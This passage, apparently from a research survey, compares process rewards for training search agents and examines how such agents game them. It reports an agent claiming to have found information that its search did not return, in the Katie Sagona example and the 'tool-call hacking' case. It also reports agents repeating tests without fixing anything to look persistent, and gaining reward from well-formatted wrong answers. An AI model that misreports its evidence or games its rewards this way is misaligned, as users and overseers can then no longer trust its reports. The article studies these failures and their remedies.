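But the reward penalizes searches that only confirm a guess. If the Orrin Library agent could guess the river as soon as it learned the birthplace, a fifth search to check the guess would lower its reward by 0.1. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from at least two passages, the 7B agent averaged only 1.34 searches. One search may be enough, since it returns three passages, but the model may also be filling gaps from memory.

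One of Sun and colleagues' success stories gives reason for concern. The agent had to say what kind of actor Katie Sagona was, given that she acted as a child. The search returned pages about three other actresses, but the agent wrote that the results had identified Sagona. It answered "child actor", which is correct but could have come from the question. The paper shows only the beginning of each page, so one of them may mention her later.

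### Better answers, fewer searches or better support

These are the results that come closest to isolating each process reward. The accuracy measures differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in searching |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R2's density reward | +0.2 to +0.7 points | Not reported |
| HiPRAG's bonus | +4.8 to +11.2 points | Over-search rate down 0.6 to 4.3 points |
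| ARBOR's rubrics | +1.5 to +2.0 points | Not reported |
| AutoSearch's efficiency reward | +1.0 point | 3.28 searches per question down to 1.36 |

Process rewards can improve answers and reduce searches, but no single method has shown a large effect on both. None of these comparisons tests whether the reward made the agent's claims better supported. An agent that maintains its accuracy with fewer searches could be writing better queries, which would favor groundedness, or relying more on parametric knowledge, which would weaken it.

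The way an agent phrases its answers can also distort comparisons. When Sun and colleagues retested HiPRAG using exact match, their 7B version scored 35.9%, below Search-R1's 41.7% with the same instruction-tuned model. Some of that gap comes from phrasing rather than searching, because HiPRAG agents tend to answer in full sentences, and a sentence beginning with "Yes" doesn't exactly match the gold answer "Yes".

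*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward based directly on how well an agent supports its answer. It uses synthetic questions, which a program can split into the facts an agent must find. The scorer checks whether the final response names the people and things involved, whether the cited pages support each fact, and whether the supported facts form a chain that leads to the answer. The Orrin Library run would fail because the agent has no page to cite for the river. This reward would give the agent a reason to run the fifth search, which AutoSearch would penalise. It is harder to use on ordinary questions, because somebody first has to work out which facts they require.

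### How agents exploit the rewards

A research agent can learn to look careful by using its search tools without basing its answer on the results. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". In an extreme case, a search returned nothing relevant, yet the agent DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on. *Proof-of-Use* attributes the problem to training that mostly rewards answers and hardly checks how the agent uses evidence. Its remedy is to make the agent state whether each result helped and which source it used, and to train it to make its answer depend on that evidence. In the same situation, an agent trained this way reported that it had found nothing and tried another tool.

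Agents can also game rewards for how they work. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives an example from agents that run computer commands. If the reward favors repeated attempts to fix and retest something, an agent can run the same test several times without fixing anything, and an LLM judge may accept this as persistence. A search agent could do the same with near-identical queries if its judge rewarded thoroughness. The paper counters this with programmed checks for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. These checks can only subtract from the reward, so an agent can't raise its score by satisfying them.

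Rewarding format carries a similar risk. Wu and colleagues kept the weight of HiPRAG's format reward low because an agent could otherwise gain from well-formatted wrong answers. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 61.2%.

The most common safeguard is to give the process reward only when the answer is correct, as Search-R2 and HiPRAG do. The best direct test of this is in *OpenReward* (2025), which trains models to judge long answers using search tools. The models searched too much when they received the process reward regardless of correctness, and too little when they received no process reward. The same probably applies to search agents, although their task is to find answers rather than judge them.

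### The cost of paying only for correct answers

Suppose an agent finds the Orrin Library's architect, her birthplace and a page about the river, but misreads that page and gives the wrong name. Search-R2's reward for this run is 0, the same as for a wrong guess without any searches. An agent that guesses correctly after one useful search earns 2.0. Because agents get the process reward only if their answer is correct, they can't gain from wrong answers, but the process reward also depends on luck.

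After training, Search-R2's 32B version failed to match the gold answer on about half of the NQ and HotpotQA test questions, and the 7B version failed on about 60%. If training runs failed at similar rates, about half or more of them received no reward for good searching. Some of the unmatched answers were probably correct but worded differently.

Two of the other methods give some credit to wrong runs. AutoSearch gives 0.025 for each search in a run that never reaches the right answer, to encourage the agent to keep looking. Even with this small amount, an agent that is unlikely to find the answer can raise its reward by searching more, so the reward needs a limit on the number of searches. ARBOR adds rubric scores whether or not the answer is correct, but their low weight limits the risk. If a density bonus of up to 1.0 were also given regardless of correctness, a wrong run in which every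 search was useful would earn 1.0, as much as a correct run with no useful searches. A bonus of at most 0.1 couldn't make up for a wrong answer.

A low weight on the rubric scores gives less protection when every run on a question is wrong. The runs then differ almost only in their rubric scores, so the agent learns whatever the judge scores highly, and the answers can't be used to check the judge's scores. ARBOR drops rubrics that favour worse answers overall, but it could keep a rubric that is unrelated to accuracy.

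Penalizing exact repeats of a search is a safer way to learn from wrong runs. A program can detect the repeats without a judge, and sending the same query to the same search engine is usually wasteful whether or not the run ends in a correct answer. But an agent could avoid these penalties by never searching, so developers would still need to reward correct answers and the evidence for them.
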